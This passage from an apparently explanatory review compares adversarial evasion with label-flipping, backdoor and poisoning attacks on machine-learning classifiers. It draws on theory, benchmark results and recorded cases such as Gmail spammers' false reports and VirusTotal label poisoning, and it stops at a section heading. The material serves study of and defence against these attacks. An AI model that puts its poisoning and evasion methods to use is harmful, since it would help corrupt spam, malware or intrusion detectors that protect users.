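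Researchers developed these methods within about four years. In September 2013 Biggio and colleagues presented a gradient-based attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) credits Biggio with the first gradient-based attacks of both kinds, poisoning and evasion. In December 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported finding a perturbation for every image they tried, on every deep network they studied. They used a slower search that balanced the size of the change against the loss for a chosen wrong label. The one-step method followed in 2014 and made attacks quick to compute. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues treated repeated projected steps as the natural way to search for the worst perturbation, and proposed training networks on the resulting images.

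The PDF attack also shows that input perturbations include more than small pixel changes. An attacker who edits a PDF file must keep it working, so researchers usually allow only additions. Even so, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) recounts experiments in which malicious files evaded a linear support vector machine after fewer than ten keywords were inserted. In the same experiments, attacks also evaded non-linear detectors, which earlier work had suggested were safe.

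### Attacks through a substitute model

All these formulas use the model's gradient, which outsiders normally cannot compute. They can instead use the gradient of a substitute trained to imitate the target, as Nassiri and colleagues did. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, note that such an attack depends on transfer, meaning the perturbation must also change the target's answer.

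Perturbations computed for one model do not reliably fool another. Szegedy and his co-authors computed perturbations of digit images for each of six models and tested them on the others. The success rate ranged from 2% to 87% across all pairs. Between two small networks that differed only in size, 20.3% of the perturbations made for the larger network fooled the smaller one, but only 6.6% of those made for the smaller fooled the larger. A heavily regularised linear classifier needed perturbations about twice as large as most of the other models did, and these fooled the other models between 34% and 76% of the time. An attacker who can make a more visible change therefore has a better chance of fooling a different model.

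These models were trained independently, without learning from one another's answers. A substitute that imitates the target should resemble it more closely, which would probably help the attacker. Someone who sends thousands of spam messages may also be content if a fifth of them get through.

### How far defences have come

Robustness to perturbed inputs is usually measured on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and AutoAttack, an automated test that combines four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled results in July 2026 for 98 models on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this test. The most robust model classified 75.28% of the images correctly under attack and 93.6% when they were unaltered, compared with 99.5% of unaltered images for the best ordinary classifier. The 98 models averaged 53.4% under attack. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes,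 30 robust models averaged 46.7% under attack with half the perturbation limit.

Even the best-defended model gives a wrong answer on about one attacked image in four. It would get 6.4% of the images wrong without an attack, and the perturbations add another 18.3 percentage points. The true error rate could be higher, because AutoAttack can miss perturbations that a better attack would find.

Recent gains have been small. In 2024, Bartoldson and his co-authors raised the best robust accuracy from about 71% to 74% with a larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. The current leader takes a network trained on perturbed images and adds *MeanSparse* (2024), a step that blocks small variations in the network's internal features.

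Bartoldson and his co-authors also projected that, with more data and larger networks, accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. In their small test with people, human accuracy on attacked images was also only about 90%. In about a tenth of cases, the perturbation had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. An image that began as a horse, for instance, might no longer look like one. A fair target is therefore nearer 90% than 100%, which puts the 75% score about 15 points short rather than 25. That is still a large gap for a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes.

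Salvatore and his co-authors offer a geometric explanation for the gap. They started with images of random noise and adjusted each one until an ordinary network classified it as a given class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated in how many directions the resulting images varied, using the formula

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If the variance is equal along k directions and zero along all others, the result is k. For the network's "cats" it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, whereas for real photographs of a class it was about 10. Since the searches started from noise, the high number means that the network has a region of confident "cat" answers close to almost any noise image. If these regions fill most of the space, a picture of a truck is probably close to one as well.

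Across 18 networks, the ones with lower-dimensional regions tended to have higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks' regions were far from the dimension of real photographs. The pattern also appeared in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text instead of a fixed list of class labels. This supports the view that perturbed inputs would remain a problem even if nobody corrupted a label.

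The explanation is still incomplete. In a simplified model that treats each region as an ellipsoid, the squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises to the maximum. A perturbation that uses the full budget on every colour value has a squared length of only about 3, so the model reproduces the trend but does not show that the regions are close enough for an actual attack. A correlation across 18 networks also does not establish that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

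Robust accuracy also describes a demanding situation, in which an attacker with full knowledge of the model perturbs every image. A model with a robust accuracy of 0% can work well for years if nobody attacks its inputs, while one that learned from flipped labels makes extra errors even without such an attack. But the test allows only small changes, a limit that real attackers often have no reason to respect. Rando and his co-authors regard resistance to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient for security. They expect language models to be harder to protect, because an attacker can write any text and developers have no precise definition of a harmful answer.

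Defending against perturbed inputs also lowers accuracy on clean ones. The most robust model's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design, but Bunzel still found an average gap of 7.6 points between robust models and ordinary ones of the same or similar design. By comparison, the 1,500 flipped labels in Dey and Islam's backdoor experiment lowered clean accuracy on the same dataset by about three points. An operator who defends against perturbed inputs may therefore accept more everyday errors than that label-flipping attack would have caused.

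### The argument that flipped labels are weak

The view has a second part, which is that corrupted labels do less harm than people fear. Its theoretical basis is a result that Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published in 1988. Suppose that each label in a two-class problem is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. A rule that errs on a share e of inputs will disagree with the noisy labels at the rate

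e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + e(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has e = 0, so it disagrees with the given labels at the rate η. As long as η is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often, and with enough examples the learner can pick out the correct one. In Angluin and Laird's bound, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². The learner needs about 2.8 times as many examples as with clean labels when 20% of labels are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are wrong.

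Deep networks can tolerate even more noise under favourable conditions. In 2017 David Rolnick and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled digits to the training data for every correctly labelled one and still obtained a test accuracy above 90%. With ten classes, a random label is correct a tenth of the time, so out of 101 labels about 11 are for the true class and about 10 are for each of the others. A large enough dataset makes that small difference detectable.

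Other work from the same period limits what Rolnick's experiment shows. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that deep networks can fit entirely random labels, and that errors on test images rise steadily as the share of random labels grows. Devansh Arpit and colleagues then showed that networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual examples. Wrong labels may therefore have little effect early in training but be memorised later. Rolnick's experiment also kept the number of correct labels fixed while adding noise, whereas flipping a label removes a correct one.

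*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, October 2026), a study of federated learning, provides experimental support using deliberate label flips. Ten simulated participants jointly adapted a model that already recognised sketches of ten objects with about 97.5% accuracy. Malicious participants relabelled all their circles as donuts. After 50 rounds, the researchers counted how many of 500 unaltered test circles the model classified as donuts.

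| Malicious participants | Circles relabelled | Test circles classified as donuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% |

The number of attackers mattered less than their share of the class's examples. Five malicious participants had no effect because they held only about a fifth of the circles, while three who held almost two thirds had some effect. Even then the attack worked slowly, and its success rate was still rising when training ended.

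The study also tested a backdoor attack, in which attackers added a white pattern to some sketches and relabelled them as donuts. With three malicious participants, 843 such sketches made the model classify 21.9% of test images with the pattern as donuts. When the same three participants relabelled 888 circles without altering the images, the attack succeeded on 12.6% of unaltered circles. The attack that also changed inputs had the higher success rate with a similar number of corrupted examples, although the two rates were measured on different test images.

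Much of this evidence concerns attackers who don't choose their flips carefully. Angluin and Laird's result depends on label errors being independent of the examples, and chosen flips are not. FALFA's flips did several times as much damage as random ones. Random changes to inputs also do little damage. The networks that failed on every chosen perturbation made no errors under somewhat larger random noise, but this doesn't show that perturbed inputs are harmless. Comparing random flips with optimised perturbations therefore exaggerates the difference between the two attacks.

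The sketch study used deliberate flips, but its attackers relabelled every circle they had instead of picking the most damaging ones. They could change only the model's last layer, because the rest was frozen. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once, and 403 of the 500 test circles had been in the data used to prepare the model, which may have made those circles harder to flip. Dey and Islam reproduced a backdoor that worked with false labels on a similar share of one class, the trucks, but that attacker had optimised the flips and the victim trained the whole network on them. The backdoor also relied on a trigger in the test images, so it doesn't show that relabelling a quarter of a class would make a model misclassify unaltered members of that class.

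## The view that both attacks exploit the same weakness

On this view, wrong labels in the training data create weaknesses that perturbations later exploit. For example, flipping one label in the toy classifier's training data reduced the shift needed to misclassify an input at 6.5 from just over 1.5 to just over 0.625.

Large neural networks can fit every training label exactly, including wrong ones, which researchers call interpolation. Suppose a classifier puts everything above 5 in class B but has memorised the wrong label A for one training point at 8. If 8 is the only input above 5 that it labels A, it still classifies practically every genuine input correctly. But an attacker who can shift inputs by up to 0.5 can move anything between 7.5 and 8.5 onto that point. Without the wrong label, those inputs would be at least 2.5 away from an error.

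Researchers call it "benign overfitting" when a model fits noisy training labels and still does well on new inputs. There is fairly strong evidence that such a model can do badly once someone perturbs those inputs. Much less evidence supports the bolder claim that perturbations work mainly because of wrong training labels.

### Experiments with memorised labels

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, began with a simple task. They took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one picture or the other. They then flipped some of the labels, trained a small network and attacked it with perturbations of up to 64/255 per pixel.

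With weak pixel noise, the examples of each digit were nearly identical, so the network could not memorise the false labels, and its error stayed low even under attack. With strong noise, it could tell the examples apart and fitted every label. Over a range of flip rates, its error on unaltered test images stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose sharply. On the full MNIST collection, error under attack grew much faster than error on unaltered images as the share of random labels increased.

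Sanyal and colleagues' plot of the network's internal representations also supports this explanation. The perturbed 0s that the network misclassified as 1s lay close to training 0s with the false label 1. Far fewer perturbations succeeded after 20 iterations of training, when the network had learned the correct labels but not yet the false ones, than after 160, when it had fitted all the labels.

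Training on freshly perturbed images, known as adversarial training, seems to prevent some of this memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted every label, but an adversarially trained one disagreed with the given label on 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. If the experiment used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were false, so the adversarially trained network still fitted about seven in eight of them.

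Adversarial training also keeps networks from fitting correctly labelled images that are unusual, such as a rare kind of cat. As Sanyal and colleagues trained networks against larger perturbations, accuracy on unaltered training images fell from 99.98% to 86.03%, and test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 81.62%. The failure to fit rare images probably explains part of why robust models are less accurate on unaltered images.

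### A guarantee for every interpolating classifier

Sanyal and colleagues also proved that wrong labels cause vulnerability, but only for data that form dense clumps, each containing a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed that condition. Their theorem concerns two-class problems and uses these quantities:

- μ is the distribution of the inputs, C is a closed and bounded region of the input space, and μ(C) is the probability that an input falls in C, which must be above zero.
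- m is the number of training examples, and η is the probability that a label is wrong, independently for each example.
- ε is the perturbation budget, and N is the smallest number of balls of radius ε/2 that together cover C.
- δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

The adversarial risk of a classifier is the probability that a random input has some point within distance ε to which the classifier gives a label other than the input's true one. If

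m ≥ (8N / (μ(C)η)) log(2N/δ),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the training data has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4. The type of model and the way it was trained make no difference. Suppose 100 balls cover all the inputs, 10% of the labels are wrong and δ is 5%. About 66,400 training examples are then enough to guarantee that an attacker can cause an error on at least a quarter of inputs.

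To prove this, Paleka and Sanyal take the class that makes up at least half of C and discard every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of that class's inputs (0.5% in the example). Because there are only N balls, the discarded ones together hold at most half of the class, so the remaining balls cover at least half.

With m examples, each remaining ball very probably contains a mislabelled training point from the class. In the example, the probability that a given ball contains no such point is at most 1 in 4,000. Any two points in a ball of radius ε/2 are at most ε apart, so an attacker can move any input of that class in the ball onto the mislabelled point, where an interpolating classifier gives the wrong answer. The class makes up at least half of C, and at least half of the class is vulnerable in this way, which gives the factor of one quarter.

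Paleka and Sanyal also compared random wrong labels with an attacker who places the same number of mislabelled points wherever they do the most harm. Random errors produce at least half the attacker's adversarial risk, provided that the perturbation budget doubles and the training set grows by a factor of roughly log m. The set has to grow because it takes more random errors to hit every region the attacker would have chosen. The budget has to double because a random error may land near the edge of a region instead of at its centre.

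Paleka and Sanyal describe random noise as almost as harmful as the worst poisoning, but these allowances are large. For 50,000 examples, log m is about 11, and with a fixed error rate the number of wrong labels grows by the same factor as the training set. Even so, the result suggests that an attacker who wants to make a model vulnerable to perturbations has less need to choose flips carefully than one who wants to lower clean accuracy.

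### Why the theorem does not explain real networks

The theorem would need an impossibly large training set for real images, because N grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, would need 10^784 examples at a budget of 0.2. A more exact count of the balls gives 5^784, or about 10^548, which is still unattainable. Yet wrong labels visibly weaken networks trained on 50,000 MNIST images.

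Paleka and Sanyal checked whether the gap could close if real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, which would reduce N. If the data varied in only k dimensions, quadrupling the budget should reduce the noise needed for a given adversarial risk by a factor of 4^k. In earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, quadrupling the budget produced the same 80% error under attack with one seventh of the noise. That implies a k of about 1.4, which is implausibly low compared with the roughly 10 that Salvatore and colleagues estimated for photographs of a single class.

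No general theorem can show that memorising wrong labels always makes a classifier vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Paleka and Sanyal describe data on a high-dimensional sphere where the training points are so far apart that some classifier can memorise exponentially many noisy labels and remain robust. The explanation for real networks therefore has to involve the particular way they fit wrong labels.

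A network may give the wrong answer over a much wider area than the mislabelled point itself. In Paleka and Sanyal's illustration, all genuine inputs lie on a line in a plane. The classifier memorises a wrong label at one point on the line, and the region where it gives that answer widens just above the line, like the head of a T. Clean accuracy hardly changes because no genuine inputs lie above the line, but a small upward shift moves any input beneath the head into the wrong region. They report experiments in which networks behave similarly, and conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the required training set grows only polynomially with the number of input dimensions and neurons.

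### Which wrong labels do the damage

Errors by human labellers do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit every label in versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Three people had labelled each image, and the majority decided its label. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. Random errors at the same rates made networks more vulnerable on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

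The likely reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual images. Researchers can measure how unusual an image is by its memorisation score, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, define as

Pr[f(x) = y] − Pr[f′(x) = y],

where f is a model trained with the example (x, y) and f′ is one trained without it. If networks give an image its assigned label 95% of the time after training on it and 15% of the time otherwise, the score is 0.8. In CIFAR-10, the images that people had mislabelled scored higher than average. Few other images resemble them, so a wrong label on one of them creates an opening that few inputs are close enough to reach.

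Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar pattern in adversarially trained networks. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then gave random labels to either the 5,000 hardest or the 5,000 easiest. Random labels on the easy images steadily lowered robust accuracy as training went on, but random labels on the hard images had little effect on it. Clean accuracy fell in both cases. An attacker who wants to make a network more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations would therefore do better to flip the labels of easy images.

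Hard images can also weaken a network without any label corruption. When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest images, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, although clean accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. The hard images made up a fifth of the training set, and most presumably had correct labels, so the underlying problem may be memorisation in general, with wrong labels as one cause. Wei and colleagues disagree, writing that the risk of adversarial attacks is not obviously related to memorisation, but they say this in passing and do not test it.

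Correcting the labels does not by itself make a model robust. Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the remaining vulnerability to the features that networks learn, which can depend on how detailed the labels are. They trained one network on CIFAR-100's 100 classes and merged its answers into the dataset's broader categories. This network was more robust than one trained directly on the broader categories at every perturbation budget they tried. Neither network was trained on deliberately corrupted labels, so the difference came from how detailed the labels were.

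### The same effect in regression

In regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, mathematicians can separate the effect of noise from other causes of vulnerability. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear models with more parameters than training examples, using the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. Under the usual conditions for benign overfitting, the model's ordinary error goes to zero as the training set grows, while its error under attack grows without limit.

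The reason is that the error under attack is at least

α²‖w‖² + ordinary error,

where α is the perturbation budget and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector (both terms are averages). Fitting the noise makes ‖w‖ large. Ordinary inputs hardly reveal this, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that lines up with the weights. If the training values contain no noise, the same procedure gives a robust model, so in this setting the noise is clearly to blame.

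Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, extended the argument to every method that fits noisy data exactly or almost exactly. They proved that no such method can achieve the best possible robustness unless the perturbations are extremely small. A looser fit, which allows errors somewhat larger than the typical noise, does not cause this loss of robustness.

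In one simulation, they fitted a smooth curve to 80 noisy points, then made two variants by changing the curve's value only at the training points. One variant came within about 0.9 of every noisy value, and the other came within 0.3. All three curves had a median squared error of 0.072 on unaltered inputs. When an attacker could shift inputs by 0.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, the error rose to 0.158 for the original curve, 0.203 for the looser variant and 0.489 for the tighter one.

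More data can make this worse, an effect that Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". With 80 training points on that scale, an attacker who can shift an input by 0.05 in either direction can reach two of them on average. With 300 points, the average rises to 7.5, and any of those points might have a large error that the model has memorised.

In higher dimensions, the points are farther apart. Peng and Yang's results imply that exact fitting prevents the error from shrinking once the budget reaches roughly n^(−1/d), for n examples in d dimensions. For 50,000 images of 784 pixels, that is about 0.99 of the full range from black to white, ignoring constants. They conclude that interpolating neural networks cannot be optimally robust, but for images of this size their theorem has the same limitation as Paleka and Sanyal's.

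Fitting noise does not always make a model fragile. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit noisy training data and still be nearly optimal against moderate perturbations.

### Perturbed images as training data

Conversely, perturbed inputs can take the place of wrong labels in training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. An image of a dog might look unchanged to a person but carry the label "cat". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images and tested the networks on normal ones.

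| Training data | Test accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Perturbed images, new class fixed by the original class | 43.7% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last result is the most striking because every dog in that case might be labeled "cat", so a network that relied on what people see in the pictures would call normal dogs cats and do worse than chance.

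Ilyas and colleagues explain this with non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and f(x) is the value of a feature, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker chooses the perturbation δ that makes y · f(x + δ) as small as possible. Ordinary training encourages a model to use any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

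If this is right, networks are vulnerable even when every label is correct, because they rely on patterns that are fragile but useful for classification. It would also explain why perturbations transfer between models, since different networks learn many of the same patterns. In a test of five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original network.

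Ilyas and colleagues accept that perturbations can have other causes, and note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't use such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are useful, and proposes judging them across several training methods instead of supervised learning alone. Whatever these patterns are called, the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that perturbations depend mainly on labelling errors.

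Fowl, Chiang and colleagues turned the experiment into an attack in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021). They perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image to mislead an ordinary network, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, but kept the correct labels. A new network trained on these images classified 6.25% of normal test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after training on the originals and 90.52% after training on images with random noise of the same size. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reports 8.2% accuracy for a recreation of the attack.

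The poisoned network had learned its training images almost perfectly, but it misclassified about 94% of the same images without the perturbations. If the attacker had perturbed images of dogs so that the first network classified them as cats, and kept the label "dog", the poisoned network classified normal cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues then replaced the correct labels with the first network's labels for the perturbed images, and accuracy rose to 75.69%. Training on a perturbed image with its correct label therefore affects a network much like training on an ordinary image with a wrong label.

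Adversarial training helps against both uses of perturbations. It restored the poisoned network's accuracy to 83.01%, while the other defences that Fowl and colleagues tried left it below 25%. Randomised smoothing can also protect against either attack by averaging a model's answers over random changes to its inputs or its training labels.

In practice, though, this kind of poisoning is quite different from label flipping, because it depends on perturbing nearly all of the training data, whereas label-only backdoors need only a few per cent of the labels. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, a network trained on the whole mixture reached 88.23% accuracy, slightly more than the 87.90% reached by training on the clean images alone. The perturbed 80% were therefore nearly useless as training data but did no further damage.

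## When the attacker must act, and what access that takes

A spammer can reword an email on any day the filter is running, and the attack takes effect as soon as the message gets through. An attacker who flips labels usually has to wait until the operator trains and deploys a new model. If a company retrains its filter on the first of each month, labels flipped on the second do no harm for about four weeks.

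The attacker also needs access to the labels. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) describe label flipping as typically a white-box attack because it requires "direct access to and control over the training labels". That is true of a data file on a company's own server, but many operators take labels from outsiders, such as users who mark a message as "not spam" or rate a chatbot's answer.

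| Route | What the attacker needs | When the harm begins |
|---|---|---|
| Alter an input | Permission to submit it | When the model judges it |
| Flip labels in a training file | Work as an annotator or data supplier, or a break-in | After the next training run |
| Send false user reports | Accounts, usually many of them | After the operator retrains on the reports |
| Upload misleading files to a sharing service | An account | After someone trains on the service's labels |
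| Flip labels supplied with a query | The ability to edit those examples | At the next query |

### Recorded attacks on labels and inputs

The clearest recorded case of label flipping by outsiders comes from Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of abuse prevention at Google, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large-scale attempts to shift the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate email this way. The spammers supplied false labels, which any user can do, and did not alter the emails. Bursztein describes these only as attempts and does not report how much they affected the filter.

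Gmail's filter has also faced altered inputs. One spammer noticed that if an email contained several copies of the same attachment, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer added a first copy full of reputable domain names, which the filter would read but the recipient would not see. Bursztein also describes underground services that test a malicious file against all the antivirus programs, and others that disguise files and offer a warranty that no program will detect them. These services suggest that many criminals are willing to pay to evade detection.

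Malware researchers often take labels from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file and see how dozens of antivirus engines classify it. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case that McAfee researchers uncovered. Someone had used a code-rewriting tool to turn one ransomware file into many variants. Some variants could not run, yet antivirus engines still classified them as the same ransomware family. AVID lists this as poisoning, although it is debatable whether the labels were wrong, since a broken copy of ransomware still contains ransomware code.

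Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Under Siege*, used the same ambiguity on purpose. They took harmless Android apps and added a tiny file that antivirus engines recognise as malware, placing it where it does nothing. In one case the file was only 55 bytes. When they uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, an average of 13 of the 62 engines flagged each one. As a control, they repackaged 20,284 apps without the malicious file, and no engine flagged any of them. The usual tools for extracting an app's features for a malware detector ignore the folder that held the file. A detector that learns from such an app is therefore trained on a harmless program's features with the label "malware", just as if someone had flipped the label.

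Lan and colleagues simulated the next step, training detectors on the corrupted data. They added five slightly altered copies of the TikTok app, labeled "malware", which made up 0.015% of the training set. Detectors set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless apps then flagged the genuine TikTok in 80% to 100% of runs. At a stricter setting of 0.1%, two of the five detectors never flagged it.

An input perturbation could not have done this, because the attacker does not control the copy of TikTok that its developer distributes. Someone who wants to discredit a competitor's product therefore has a reason to attack the labels. That reason is weaker for someone who wants their own malware to pass, because getting it labelled "harmless" on VirusTotal would first require an attack on inputs to evade the antivirus engines.

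### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Recorded evasions look very different from those in most research papers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that runs a deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used simple tricks that have been known for decades.

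This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they "cannot prove it (yet)". The company's sample contained only pages near the decision boundary, so it would have excluded any page that the detector confidently called safe. Gradient attacks often produce such confident errors, as the fast gradient sign method did on handwritten digits.

Their argument about the effort an attack takes is stronger. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an algorithm. Researchers usually measure the effort by counting queries, which leaves out the time people spend on the attack. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021,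 only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

Deployed systems can also make queries less useful. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on repeated queries. The detector does not respond instantly, so a spammer may not learn which change made the difference. Attackers face greater obstacles with network intrusion detectors. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that outsiders cannot see such a detector's output. An attacker must also turn each change in the measurements into real network traffic that still carries out the intrusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model,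 the most practical option, though elShehaby and Matrawy note that these give inconsistent results.

These difficulties apply more to one method of evasion than to evasion in general. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could make random changes and keep whichever works best. Attackers can also alter real programs instead of lists of measurements, though they must preserve each program's format. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, generated 44,347 altered Windows malware files, of which 98.35% evaded EMBER, a malware classifier widely used in research. In a second set of 33,596 files, 92.20% evaded it. A commercial product with several layers of defence would probably catch more of them.

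The recorded attacks on labels are equally crude. The Gmail spammers relied on volume, and nothing in Bursztein's account suggests that they chose messages with an optimisation method such as FALFA. But crudeness probably weakens label flipping more than it weakens evasion. Random flips did far less damage than chosen ones in Chang and colleagues' tests, while decades-old tricks still get phishing pages past a modern detector. On this evidence, evasion is the better option for attackers who lack technical skill and want their own content to pass.

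### Do attackers need small perturbations?

A separate objection concerns the perturbation budget. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system where an attacker would have to use changes too small for people to notice, and found no compelling example. Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method, was a co-author.

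An attacker may not need to keep changes to an input small. Researchers often justify studying small perturbations with the example of a stop sign that a self-driving car misreads, but an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on any model. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to avoid copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers design images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Malware authors have to keep their programs working but have no reason to keep them similar to earlier ones.

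Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier research on spam and malware from their criticism because that research used more realistic assumptions. Their objection weakens the case for using robust accuracy to measure security, but it hardly reduces the threat of evasion. A model that fails on a quarter of images when attackers can make only tiny changes is unlikely to do better when they can change whatever they like.

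### Flipping labels at the moment of use

An attacker can flip labels for an in-context model without waiting for a training run. Nassiri and colleagues tested this on two collections of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT (traffic from internet-connected household devices). In each run, the model received 2,000 labelled rows, half benign and half malicious, and classified 1,000 others. The attacker relabelled malicious rows as benign. The researchers ran each setting five times and averaged the results.

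Flipping labels on CIC-IDS2017 had little effect until a large share were flipped. With 10% flipped, TabPFN-2.5 was right 99.6% of the time and TabICL 99.2%. TabICL's accuracy dropped sharply at 20%, but the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. If the 20% refers to all 2,000 rows, as it does in the study's backdoor test, 400 of the 1,000 malicious rows had the wrong label.

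To test evasion, they perturbed rows that the model had classified correctly and measured how often its prediction changed. They then repeated the test with random noise of up to the same size and subtracted that rate from the first. The difference shows how much the attacker gains by choosing the direction of the change. They also tested XGBoost, a conventional model built from decision trees.

| Model | Accuracy with 20% of labels flipped (CIC-IDS2017 / N-BaIoT) | Evasion rate minus noise rate, CIC-IDS2017 | Evasion rate minus noise rate, N-BaIoT |
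|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 98.9% / 99.6% | 38.0 points at ε = 0.20 | 54.3 points at ε = 0.30 |
| TabICL | 88.2% / 86.9% | 35.1 points at ε = 0.05 | 51.4 points at ε = 0.50 |
| XGBoost | Not tested | 38.5 points at ε = 0.30 | 52.0 points at ε = 0.10 |

On CIC-IDS2017, the computed perturbation fooled TabICL 35.1 percentage points more often than the random-noise control at the smallest budget, but only 0.6 points more often at the largest. TabICL's high evasion rate at the largest budget therefore reflects a general sensitivity to changed inputs. On N-BaIoT, by contrast, XGBoost's predictions changed on 64.7% of perturbed rows at the largest budget, but on only 26.1% of noisy ones.

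The evasion figures don't show that evasion is the stronger attack, even though they look far worse than the label-flipping ones. Under label flipping, TabICL's 88.2% accuracy means that it got about 118 of every 1,000 rows wrong without the attacker altering any of them, whereas each evasion requires the attacker to alter that particular row. The two budgets are not comparable either, because the evasion attack used 50 optimisation steps to find a harmful direction, while the label attack was a simple baseline with no comparison between chosen and random flips. The evasion attacker could also change every measurement freely, so some perturbed rows may not correspond to traffic that a real intruder could send.

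This part of the study did not test label flipping on XGBoost, which was trained on clean data and never received the flipped rows. Its steady 99.8% accuracy therefore shows only that the attack worked through the supplied examples.

An attacker who could alter both the examples and the query did much better. On CIC-IDS2017, when ten of the 2,000 example rows carried a trigger and a false label, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of triggered malicious rows as benign, and TabICL 99.7%. In-context models therefore remove the delay between a label flip and its harm, but the attacker still needs to alter the examples, which someone who only submits queries can't do.

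### How inputs in use become training data

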